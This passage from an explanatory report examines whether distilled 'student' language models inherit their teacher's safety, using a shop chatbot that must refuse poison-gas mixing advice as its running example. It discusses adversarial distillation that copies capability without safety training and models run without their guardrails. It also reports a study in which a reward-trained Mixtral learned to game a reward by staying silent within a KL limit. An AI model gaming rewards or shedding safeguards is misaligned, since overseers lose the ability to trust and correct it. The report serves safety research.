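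The first part allows unsafe help in up to 1,000 of ten million English conversations a year. The ten failed attacks support a separate limit of 26% on a comparable team's chance of success. The ten withheld contexts support the same limit on the share of contexts in which the procedure fails, but only for contexts drawn from the same pool. For Welsh, the owners can report what their search found, but they can't claim a failure rate until they sample conversations with Welsh-speaking customers.

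## Relying on the teacher's safety assessment

The shop's owners may well ask why they should pay for so much testing when the large model's developer has already assessed it and judged it safe to release. Their student is much smaller and only imitates that model.

The argument for relying on the teacher's assessment has four premises:

1. The assessors were right that the teacher's risk is acceptable.
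2. The student is no more capable than the teacher.
3. The student's safeguards are no weaker than the teacher's.
4. People use the student in similar settings.

If all four hold, the student's risk should be acceptable too. But a student that is far less capable than its teacher can still do more harm if it agrees to requests the teacher would refuse.

A safety assessment usually contains two kinds of finding. Capability findings describe how much a model could help with something dangerous if it tried, and safeguard findings describe how reliably the model, or the software around it, prevents such help.

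### Comparing a new model with an assessed one

OpenAI made this kind of comparison for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, reported that even a version they fine-tuned for maximum harm "underperforms OpenAI o3, a model that is below Preparedness High capability level" for biological risk and cybersecurity. "High" is a level in OpenAI's risk framework that calls for additional safeguards.

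The claim is only about capability, which OpenAI's researchers measured. For biology, they gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system. They then compared the results with those of other models. Because the researchers had tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, the argument doesn't depend on the model refusing harmful requests.

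The same reasoning would work if the assessed model were the new model's teacher. A developer who skipped the measurement, assuming that a student can't outperform its teacher, would have a much weaker case.

### Is the student less capable?

A distilled model is usually less capable than its teacher. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare laboratories that depend on distillation to a water-skier, who can follow the boat closely but never overtakes it. Distillation can still bring large gains. A small DeepSeek model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

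Small size alone is poor evidence of low capability. VibeThinker-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina, matches models 200 to 333 times its size on competition mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. It also solved 123 of 128 programming-contest problems published after its training ended, more than Claude Opus 4.6. On GPQA-Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, it fell well behind the larger models. Sina's researchers conclude that reasoning fits into a small model and broad factual knowledge doesn't. If they are right, a student's small size is some evidence that it can't help develop a pathogen, but much weaker evidence that it can't find software vulnerabilities.

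These results don't show a student outperforming its own teacher. That could happen through further training, because once a developer rewards the student for results, the teacher's ability no longer limits it. It could also happen when a student has several teachers, as DeepSeek-V4 does. If one specialist teacher is strong in chemistry but weak at long tasks, and the reverse is true of another, assessors might clear both, but a student that combines their strengths could still be dangerous.

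A weaker student can also be more useful to an attacker than its teacher because it is cheaper to run. Suppose the teacher breaks into a system in 20% of attempts and the student in 5%, but the student costs a twentieth as much per attempt. An attacker can then make 20 attempts with the student for the price of one with the teacher. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

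Treating the teacher as a ceiling is also difficult because tests may not find its full capability. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network, and the model broke in on all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute stressed that its results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, and a teacher that scored 40 in its assessment could reach 65 with better prompting. A student that can reach 62 is less capable than this teacher but still dangerous. The ceiling is useful only if the assessors tried hard to bring out the teacher's abilities and it still scored well below the dangerous level.

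### Do the safeguards carry over?

The worry that distilled models don't inherit their teacher's safety guarantees is strongest for adversarial distillation, in which somebody trains on a model's outputs without permission. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), malicious actors can copy a model's core capabilities this way without necessarily copying its safety measures. In the brief's example, a student may learn the teacher's coding ability but little or none of its safety training.

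This is plausible because someone who wants a model that can break into computers will fill the transfer set with thousands of the teacher's programming solutions and has no reason to collect refusals. The shop's transfer set has a milder form of the same problem, since most of its messages are about orders and stains. Even including refusals isn't always enough, since at least two of Zhang and colleagues' student models became less safe after training on a safer model's replies.

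The brief contains no measurements, and the Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also share information to stop competitors from distilling their models, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. A competitor that can cheaply copy an expensive model hurts the developer's business whether or not the copy is dangerous. But distillers are also paying customers, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic may be giving up 5% to 7% of its revenue by blocking them.

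Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher who works on the Olmo models, describes distillation as standard in the industry and the use of closed models for it as a long-standing grey area. Olmo itself learned from a mix of open and closed models. None of this makes the technical claim false. Experiments are needed to determine whether safeguards carry over, but their results don't settle who should be allowed to distil.

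On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published an experiment on the capability half of the claim. Its models help users with coding and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI was concerned that a student trained on these harmless outputs could learn skills that also work for attacks. The researchers trained two students, both starting from the same pretrained model, on a teacher's work on such tasks. One student received the teacher's exact reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. The other received what users normally see: final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's interactions with software tools.

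After this fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. Both students then had further training by reinforcement learning. After that, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student with the exact traces did better only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports a slightly more favourable result, that the advantage persisted at higher computation budgets. Neither account gives scores, so the size of the differences is unclear.

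OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber capability. The evidence is mixed, because the students' ranking reversed at lower computing budgets. The comparison also measures only what the exact traces added to the visible content, not how much of the teacher's capability either student acquired or whether either learned to refuse. The reversal is the most useful result for anyone who wants to treat the teacher's capability as an upper limit on the student's. Since the ranking of two models can change with the computing budget, a developer should compare student and teacher at several budgets, after any further training the student will get.

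Some safeguards are outside the teacher model. A company that runs a large model often adds classifiers, separate programs that check messages and replies and block the dangerous ones. The OpenAI models in the UK institute's hacking test lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have, which shows how easily a capable model can be run without its safeguards.

Suppose the shop's teacher gives unsafe help in reply to 2% of harmful requests, and a classifier blocks 95% of those replies. Users then get unsafe help on 0.1% of harmful requests, which may be the figure in the assessment. A student that copies the teacher perfectly, but runs without the classifier, gives unsafe help on 2%, twenty times as often. If the owners collected their transfer set through the filtered service, the student was trained on fewer unsafe replies, but it still has no classifier to catch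 its mistakes on new messages. The owners can add one, but they would have to test how well it works on the student's replies.

### Is the student used in the same way?

Developers often distil a model so they can use it somewhere else. The Frontier Model Forum lists running AI on users' own devices as one benefit of authorised distillation. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once, but it may not be able to do any of this for a copy on somebody's phone. If the weights are public, users can also train the student further, and Shang and colleagues found that even harmless mathematics training weakened refusals.

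If a student has the same failure rate as its teacher but costs so much less to run that it handles a hundred times as many conversations, it gives unsafe help a hundred times as often. If assessors tested the teacher only as a chat assistant, their results are little evidence of how safe a student that can issue refunds will be.

### What the EU's Code of Practice permits

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this shortcut. AI developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It sets out when a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provision isn't specific to distillation, but a teacher can serve as the reference.

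The comparison is made separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. A student in the mould of VibeThinker might therefore qualify for one risk and not for another. The teacher can be the reference model if:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report;
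- the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code presumes that developers know enough about their own models, and about other developers' models if they have all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A company that has only queried another developer's model would struggle to meet that condition.

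The student then qualifies if:

- the developer, having identified the risks, foresees no materially different way for the student to cause harm;
- the student scores no higher than the teacher on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk;
- the developer knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

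The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and justify the whole comparison in its report to the AI Office.

In return, for that risk, the developer doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards, as the Code otherwise requires. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and report. It still has to evaluate the student itself. If the teacher later loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

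These conditions match premises 2 to 4 fairly closely, but they are stricter about capability than about safeguards. They require benchmark scores for capability but base the safeguards test on what the developer knows and could reasonably foresee. Distillation can produce differences that developers don't know about until they look for them. Shang and colleagues' two student models seemed equally safe until they were trained on mathematics. But a developer who has read about such experiments could hardly call a loss of refusals unforeseeable, and much depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets foreseeability. The conditions are also generous in allowing an older reference model, which need not have passed the Code's full assessment.

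Capability alone can exempt a developer from the Code's separate commitment to protect a model against theft. The exemption applies if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The same comparison wouldn't show whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Most distilled models will never need the provision. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, and the shop is not one of them.

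### New York's RAISE Act

New York at first did nearly the reverse and let a student model inherit its teacher's regulatory status. The governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced "frontier" models, on 19 December 2025. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), that version applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and to models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

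The amended RAISE Act no longer covers a model merely because it was distilled. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the legislature followed California's definition of a frontier model and removed the part about knowledge distillation. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

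A student is now covered only if its own training reaches the computing threshold, and few small students will reach it. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens takes about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or about 2.7% of the threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A large company that distils its own frontier model keeps its duties for that model, but the student can fall outside the definition. That exclusion results from how the legislature wrote the definition and is not evidence that the student is safe.

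### What the shop's owners can use

Suppose the large model's developer tried hard to make it help with biological weapons, and it fell well short of the dangerous level. The shop's student is smaller, and its training was about stains and refunds, so it is very unlikely to do better unless it already had that ability before distillation. The owners could check for that with a few quick benchmarks and don't need to hire biologists.

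This ceiling doesn't help with the poisonous gas. Knowing which two cleaning products are dangerous together takes very little capability, and a student that can advise customers to keep them apart already has most of that knowledge. The shop's safety depends on whether the student refuses and whether anything catches the failure when it doesn't. The teacher's assessment can't establish either of these, or whether the student is honest or keeps to its task. The owners have to test all of this in the student, with its own classifier and software in place.

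The teacher's failures are more informative here than its successes. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that distillation can readily pass on errors, so the messages that made the teacher fail are good first tests for the student. If the assessment lists many such messages, the owners may want to choose a different teacher before training the student.

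## Students that decline or ask for help in unfamiliar situations

The shop's owners can't claim a failure rate for Welsh without testing in Welsh, because the student has to answer every message, even when its training doesn't determine the answer. Suppose it could instead decline, or pass the message to the large model or a member of staff. The owners want it to do this only when its training leaves the answer open, since a student that declines everything is useless. Several proofs show that this is possible under demanding conditions.

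### Declining single messages

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such guarantee for new inputs of any kind. Its learner receives familiar inputs with the teacher's answers, new inputs without answers, and a set of candidate classifiers, one of which always answers as the teacher does. The new inputs can come from anywhere, even an attacker who can inspect the trained classifier. The learner outputs a classifier and a rule for which inputs to decline.

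To see how this works, suppose a program gives each message a danger score from 0 to 100, and the teacher refuses every message above some cut-off that the student has to learn. In the transfer set, the teacher helped with every message that scored 30 or less and refused every message that scored 70 or more. No message scored in between. The student settles on a cut-off of 50, and then 1,000 new messages arrive:

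| Score | New messages | Student would | Does the training settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 500 | help | yes |
| Between 30 and 50 | 100 | help | no |
| Between 50 and 70 | 3 | refuse | no |
| 70 or more | 397 | refuse | yes |

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, searches for rivals to the student. A rival is a candidate that gives all the right answers on the transfer set but disagrees with the student on more than a chosen share of the new messages, say 1%. A candidate with a cut-off of 30 is a rival because it refuses the 100 messages that the student would help with, so the student declines those 100. A candidate with a cut-off just below 70 disagrees on only three messages, or 0.3%, so the student still answers them. The search ends when no rival is left.

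When the search ends, the student is wrong on at most 1% of the new messages, because otherwise the teacher's own cut-off would be a rival and the search would have continued. The search takes fewer than 100 rounds because each one removes more than 1% of the new messages. Every rival agrees with the student on the whole transfer set, so the student never declines a message from that set and will rarely decline fresh messages from the same source.

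Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that a student that declines whenever its training leaves the answer open may decline everything, even when nothing has changed. Suppose the owners know that the teacher refuses at most one particular message, and it isn't in the transfer set. Any unseen message could be that message, so a student with this rule declines them all. Rejectron answers all 1,000 new messages if they are all different, because each rival theory disagrees with the student on only one of them. If an attacker sends the same message 100 times, the student declines it. The learner needs to see the new messages because an attacker who has found one mistake can repeat it, and only those messages reveal the repetition.

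The guarantee limits two quantities. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{errors on new inputs} \le 2\varepsilon^*, \qquad \text{declined familiar inputs} \le \varepsilon^*$$

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs of each kind. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the set of candidates is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the candidates can give every possible combination of answers. For cut-offs, $d$ is 1. With 200,000 inputs of each kind and 95% confidence, the student gives wrong answers to at most 4.6% of new inputs and declines at most 2.3% of familiar ones.

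An error here is an answer that disagrees with the teacher's, so the guarantee is relative to the teacher. It doesn't limit how many new inputs the student declines, and no method could do so in every case, because declining all of them is sometimes right. In the earlier example of odd and even points, any learner that had to answer could get at least half of the even points wrong, but one allowed to decline would decline them. But the share of new inputs declined is at most the share of familiar inputs declined plus the total variation distance between the two sources.

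Kalai and Kanade put a price on declining instead. If an error costs 1 and declining costs $\alpha$, their method chooses what to decline so as to minimise the worst average cost over all candidates that fit the transfer set. The expected cost is then at most

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{total variation distance}) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a distance of 0.2 and the same cut-offs, that is 0.0202, nearly all of it for declining.

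Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. It trains one classifier to read the letters and another to tell familiar inputs from new ones, and declines inputs that look new. The first classifier was trained on eight lower-case letters. One test mixed in capitals, and the other mixed in thousands of near-copies of a few images that this classifier misread. With a suitable setting, the method made few errors on either test and declined few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to decline without seeing the new inputs first, also did well on the capitals test, with an error rate of 0.8%. It failed on the test with repeated images, which looked ordinary one at a time. So a student can sometimes recognise natural novelty without seeing the new inputs first, but this did not extend to the repeated images.

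### Stopping partway through a task

When the student issues refunds, each action changes what it sees next, and it may need to stop partway through. Goel and colleagues extended Rejectron to this case in 2026 work on learning when to stop. Their student has records of the teacher's situations and actions in a familiar environment, but only of the situations the same teacher went through in the new one. Their example is a car company with full records from its own fleet but only public dashcam footage from a new city.

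The student must rarely stop in the familiar environment. In the new one, the cost it runs up before stopping must be close to what the teacher's actions would have cost up to the same rule for stopping. For a teacher that always does the same thing in the same situation, the method works like this:

1. The developer collects all candidate policies that match every recorded action of the teacher, and picks one as the student.
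2. From the same collection, the developer picks a small group of validators, using the new environment's records to find ones that disagree with the student early.
3. In service, the student acts as long as every validator would do the same, and stops at the first disagreement.

The teacher's true policy could be any in the collection, and at least one validator has to disagree with the student before the student departs from that policy. If we draw $K$ validators and one further policy at random from the same pool, each of the $K+1$ is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the student. The further policy is therefore strictly first with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, or 1% with 99 validators. Goel and colleagues used a standard theorem about two-player games to turn this into a way of choosing validators that works, on average over the recorded runs, against every policy in the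 collection, including the teacher's.

The number of validators depends only on the error the owners will accept, not on the length of the task. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would need a number of runs that grows with the square of the length. The new limits are still loose. With a million candidate policies, 200,000 recorded runs from each environment and 95% confidence, one choice of settings limits stops in the familiar environment to 3.9% of runs and the extra loss in the new one to 15% of the largest possible loss in a run.

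Many teachers vary their actions in the same situation, so a single disagreement may mean little. With these teachers, the student keeps a running total of the differences between its own probabilities and each validator's, and stops when any total passes a threshold. This takes far more data. The limit can fall as slowly as in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of labelled runs, so halving it can take 32 times as many runs.

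Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated moon lander that learned in still air and then had to land in wind, with a stronger push at the start. Each of the 20 trials used three validators and 30 runs from each environment. With a suitable threshold, the lander almost never handed over control in still air but often did in wind, which lowered the flight's penalty score. They chose the validators with a less demanding rule of thumb instead of the proven method, so the test supports the idea more than the theorem.

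This setting suits language models less well than cars. In a chat, the situation is the text so far, which includes everything the teacher has already written. If the owners have records of the large model using the refund software, they usually have its actions too, so they can train the student on those actions.

### An imitator that asks

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a student that doesn't need advance records of the new situation. The student never stops training, and it can ask the teacher for help at any step and learn from the reply. The environment also never has to restart, whereas the proof for DAgger requires repeated runs. This matters for a company that can't restart its relationship with a client after a mistake.

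The student keeps a list of models of the teacher, each of which gives a probability to every action after any history. Each model has a weight, which expresses how plausible it is. At every step, the student does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
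3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the student asks the teacher, who chooses the action.
4. If the teacher chose, the student multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose that a customer asks in Welsh for the gas, that a reply can begin in three ways, and that the student has two models of the teacher. In Model 1, the teacher refuses in Welsh as it does in English. In Model 2, it refuses only in English.

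| First word | Model 1 (weight 0.6) | Model 2 (weight 0.4) | Lowest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.580 |
| "The" | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.128 |
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.292 |
| Ask the teacher | | | 0.80 | |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would use the weighted average and open with "Sure" 29% of the time. The cautious student opens with "Sure" without asking only 2% of the time, and asks the teacher 80% of the time. If Model 1 is true, the teacher will mostly answer "Sorry", and each "Sorry" makes Model 2 nine times less plausible relative to Model 1. With $\alpha=0.001$, the student drops Model 2 after three such answers and then stops asking about messages like this.

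As long as the true model is on the kept list, the lowest probability can't exceed the teacher's, so the student never chooses an action more often than the teacher would. Including the times when the student asks and the teacher chooses, an action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as under the teacher alone, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking. In the table this factor is 1.8. The factors multiply over a run, but if the probabilities of asking never add up to more than 1, any outcome is at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as under the teacher alone. A low KL divergence on the transfer set could not guarantee such a limit on the probability ratio.

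Cohen and colleagues' main theorem doesn't assume that the student asks so rarely. Let $p$ be the probability that some bad event happens within $t$ steps if the teacher takes all of them. If the student takes over, the probability that the event happens while the true model stays on the kept list is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\big(\ln r - 3\ln\ln(1+r^{1/3})\big)^3}, \qquad r=\frac{t^2 s}{27p}, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

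where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the true model's starting weight. The theorem requires that the environment and the teacher respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Customers who behave differently once they know that a person has taken over would break this condition.

The limit shrinks to zero as $p$ does, so an event that is unlikely enough under the teacher stays unlikely under the student. But it shrinks extremely slowly. In the two-model example with $\alpha=0.001$, the limit for a single step is below 100% only if $p$ is below roughly one in $10^{2,338}$. By comparison, the simple cap for one step is $2p$. The theorem is valuable mainly because it needs no assumption about how the environment works, and because a companion result shows that the student asks less and less often, with the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time at most $s$. The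 probability that the student ever loses the true model is at most $\alpha/w$, or 0.17% in the example.

In a toy test, the student performed far better than these limits require. It worked for a travel agency with three fussy clients, and for each request it had to specify four features of a restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. The teacher chose the features partly at random, in proportions that suited each client, and a client who saw strong evidence of the wrong proportions would leave. The student considered 531,441 models of the teacher. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the teacher for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Only about three steps in eight brought a request, so it asked for help on about 4% of requests. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$.

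### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a language model further, while limiting its KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model learned by imitating a trusted teacher, they might hope that this limit also keeps the new student close to the teacher. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the limit does not guarantee this.

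Suppose customers rate replies that begin with "Sure" more highly, and the developer rewards the student for high ratings. Using the probabilities in the table above, a student that always says "Sure" is $\ln(1/0.292)$, or 1.2 nats, from the Bayesian imitator, so a KL limit of 2 nats would allow it. But if Model 1 is true, the student is $\ln(1/0.02)$, or 3.9 nats, from the teacher. The limit allows this student because the imitator gave "Sure" a high probability, which it did only because it didn't know what the teacher does in Welsh.

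More training data hardly helps, at least for an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable model of the teacher, with more weight on simpler ones. For each such model, there is another that behaves identically until some event first occurs, then pursues the reward by whatever means work best. The second model's program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$, enough to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good strategy, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. The two models make the same predictions before the event, so no amount of data from before it can change that ratio.

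The event could be the first message in Welsh. When it happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's probability belongs to copies that pursue the reward. A student that is certain to pursue the reward is therefore at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, from the imitator, however long it continues. If $\Delta$ is 100, a lifetime limit of 70 nats permits this behavior, even if the teacher would never behave that way. With more data, the simplest events that haven't yet happened become harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

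They then looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from 2023. They trained a copy to write a schoolteacher's lines in a conversation, rewarding it when the pupil's replies sounded positive. Unmodified Mixtral wrote the pupil's lines. The researchers limited the trained copy to 10 or 20 nats from the original over a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the schoolteacher learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the pupil counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used much of the 20 nats, but staying silent used very little more. With 10 nats, the schoolteacher was silent less consistently.

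GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original's conversations to those of the 20-nat version 89% of the time. If Mixtral copied people perfectly, a 10-nat limit would allow behavior as rare as about one in 22,000 real conversations. The researchers doubt that schoolteachers keep answering with silence even that often. A 20-nat limit averages only 0.08 nats per token, so developers who watch the per-token figure could easily miss such a change. The test doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earns this reward.

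As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the student's distance from the imitator that asks for help. This imitator's probabilities never exceed the teacher's while the true model is on the kept list, so a student within 2 nats of the imitator is also within 2 nats of the teacher. Always saying "Sure" would now be at least 3.9 nats from the imitator. Sometimes no behaviour fits within the limit, so the student has to ask for help. Nobody could test this in 2024 because there was no known way to run such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

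### Whether the conditions hold for a distilled student

All the main guarantees above assume that some candidate matches the teacher exactly, which is probably false because a distilled student is usually smaller than its teacher. Even a small mismatch can weaken the guarantees substantially. If the best candidate disagrees with the teacher on 1% of inputs in each source, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee keeping both the error rate on new inputs and the rate of declining familiar inputs below 3.5%. For whole runs, Goel and colleagues' limits grow with the square root of the best candidate's failure rate, so a candidate that departs from the teacher in 1% of runs gives limits on the order of 10%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda left the case of an approximate match open and gave no general advice on choosing $\alpha$, whose suitable value depends on the unknown weight of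 the true model.

Computation is another obstacle. Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the candidate with the fewest errors on any set of examples. Kalai and Kanade note that this is intractable in the worst case, even for some very simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives the first efficient algorithms for a few classes, including linear classifiers and small decision trees. These algorithms require the familiar inputs to follow a known, convenient pattern, such as a bell curve in every direction, and customer messages don't. A developer can replace the exact search with ordinary neural network training, which may well find the important rivals, but failing to find one then no longer proves that none exists.

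A student that asks for help also needs help to be available. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, and the student hands over 2% of them to staff who can manage 250. Then an advertisement on Welsh television brings in another 1,000 conversations a day, all in Welsh, and the student correctly hands over every one. The staff now face 1,200. The student could hand these over to the large teacher model instead. If the student costs a twentieth as much to run as the teacher, the total bill is about 16% of the cost of using the teacher for everything. But the safety of those replies then depends on the teacher, so customers will get unsafe help in Welsh if the teacher gives it.

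Finally, stopping must be safe. A student that halts after cancelling an order but before paying the refund leaves the customer with neither the goods nor the money. If a customer writes in Welsh that she has already mixed two products and is coughing, declining to answer could be the most dangerous thing the student does. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't account for the harm in either case. Goel and colleagues also consider the cost of a whole run in which the teacher takes over as soon as the student stops. A limit on that cost covers a student that gets into serious trouble before handing over, but only if the teacher takes over immediately. The shop therefore needs a safe fallback for each kind of task, such as a fixed message in several languages telling anyone who feels unwell to get into fresh air and call for help.

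### Deciding when a language model should hand over

The easiest rule is for the shop's student to hand a message over to the large model when it is unsure, for example when it gives no opening word a probability of at least 0.8. In the earlier example of three possible openings, Student A gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.70, so it would hand over the request for the gas. Student B gave it 0.88, so it would reply itself. The rule works only if the student is unsure where it is wrong, so a student that wrongly opens with "Sure" 95% of the time in Welsh would never hand those messages over.

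The owners could train several students and hand over when they disagree, which roughly imitates the kept list of models. But students trained the same way can make the same mistake, as all fifty would in the toy shop where the Welsh weight stayed at zero. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* suggests such groups as a possible step towards the imitator that asks for help. It does not recommend them where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

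A more demanding version could be based on Rejectron. The owners collect some Welsh messages and train a rival to disagree with the first student on them. The rival is trained on the transfer set with the first student's decisions, counted many times over, and on the Welsh messages with the opposite of the first student's decisions, counted once. If the rival can learn both, the transfer set didn't determine what to do in Welsh. A large network that recognises Welsh will almost certainly succeed, so the student would have to hand over every Welsh message. That may be far too cautious, given how well Qin and colleagues' models refused in languages missing from their transfer set. Rejectron's proof has to allow for every candidate that fits the data, including ones that ordinary training would hardly ever produce. For the same reason, its numerical limits are useless for large networks. With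 a VC dimension of only 1,000 and 200,000 messages of each kind, Goldwasser and colleagues' limit on errors still exceeds 100%.

Whichever rule the owners choose, they can measure how well it works on a sample from the new source. Suppose the student receives 3,000 randomly chosen Welsh messages, hands over 2,400 and answers the other 600 safely. By the rule of three, the owners can be 95% confident that it gives unsafe help on at most 0.1% of all Welsh messages, and likewise on at most 0.5% of those it answers. They should report both limits, along with the share of messages handed over in Welsh (80%) and in English. They also need to test the replies that customers get after a handover.

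The messages that the student hands over can also help train it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a system that must answer immediately could still run its check once a day and flag the doubtful cases. The shop could do this every night, send the flagged messages to the large model, and add the large model's replies to the transfer set. After a few weeks, the student would have Welsh examples to learn from. Until then, Welsh-speaking customers would wait longer for an answer than everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues warn about this kind of unequal treatment, and about developers who let a system decline when they could have collected more representative data. If the owners know that they have Welsh-speaking customers, they should put Welsh messages in the transfer set before the student is deployed.

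## Proving properties of the student mathematically

Even with Welsh messages in the transfer set, the owners can test the student on only some of the messages it might receive. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including those nobody has written down. It doesn't rely on a sample, as statistical certificates do, or on a candidate that matches the teacher, as guarantees through abstention do. But somebody has to express the set of inputs and the property as formulas, and the proof has to be feasible for a network of the student's size.

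### Carrying bounds through a network

Formal verification starts with a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set.

Suppose a tiny student reads only two numbers about each message, both between 0 and 1. The number $a$ measures how much the message is about mixing products, and $b$ how much it is about gas. The student has two neurons:

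$$h_1 = \max(0,\ a+b-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ a-b)$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The student refuses when its output, $h_1 - h_2 + 0.1$, is positive. The owners want to prove that it refuses whenever $a$ and $b$ are both at least 0.6.

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Here $a+b-1$ lies between 0.2 and 1, so $h_1$ does too. The difference $a-b$ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.4. The lower bound on the output is therefore $0.2-0.4+0.1=-0.1$, which is negative, so the proof fails.

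The student does in fact refuse all these messages, and its true lowest output is 0.3. Interval arithmetic combined the lowest $h_1$, which requires $a=0.6$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $a=1$. No message can have both. The verifier can reduce this error by splitting the range of $a$ in two and treating each half separately:

| Range of $a$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
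| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

The output is positive in both halves, which completes the proof.

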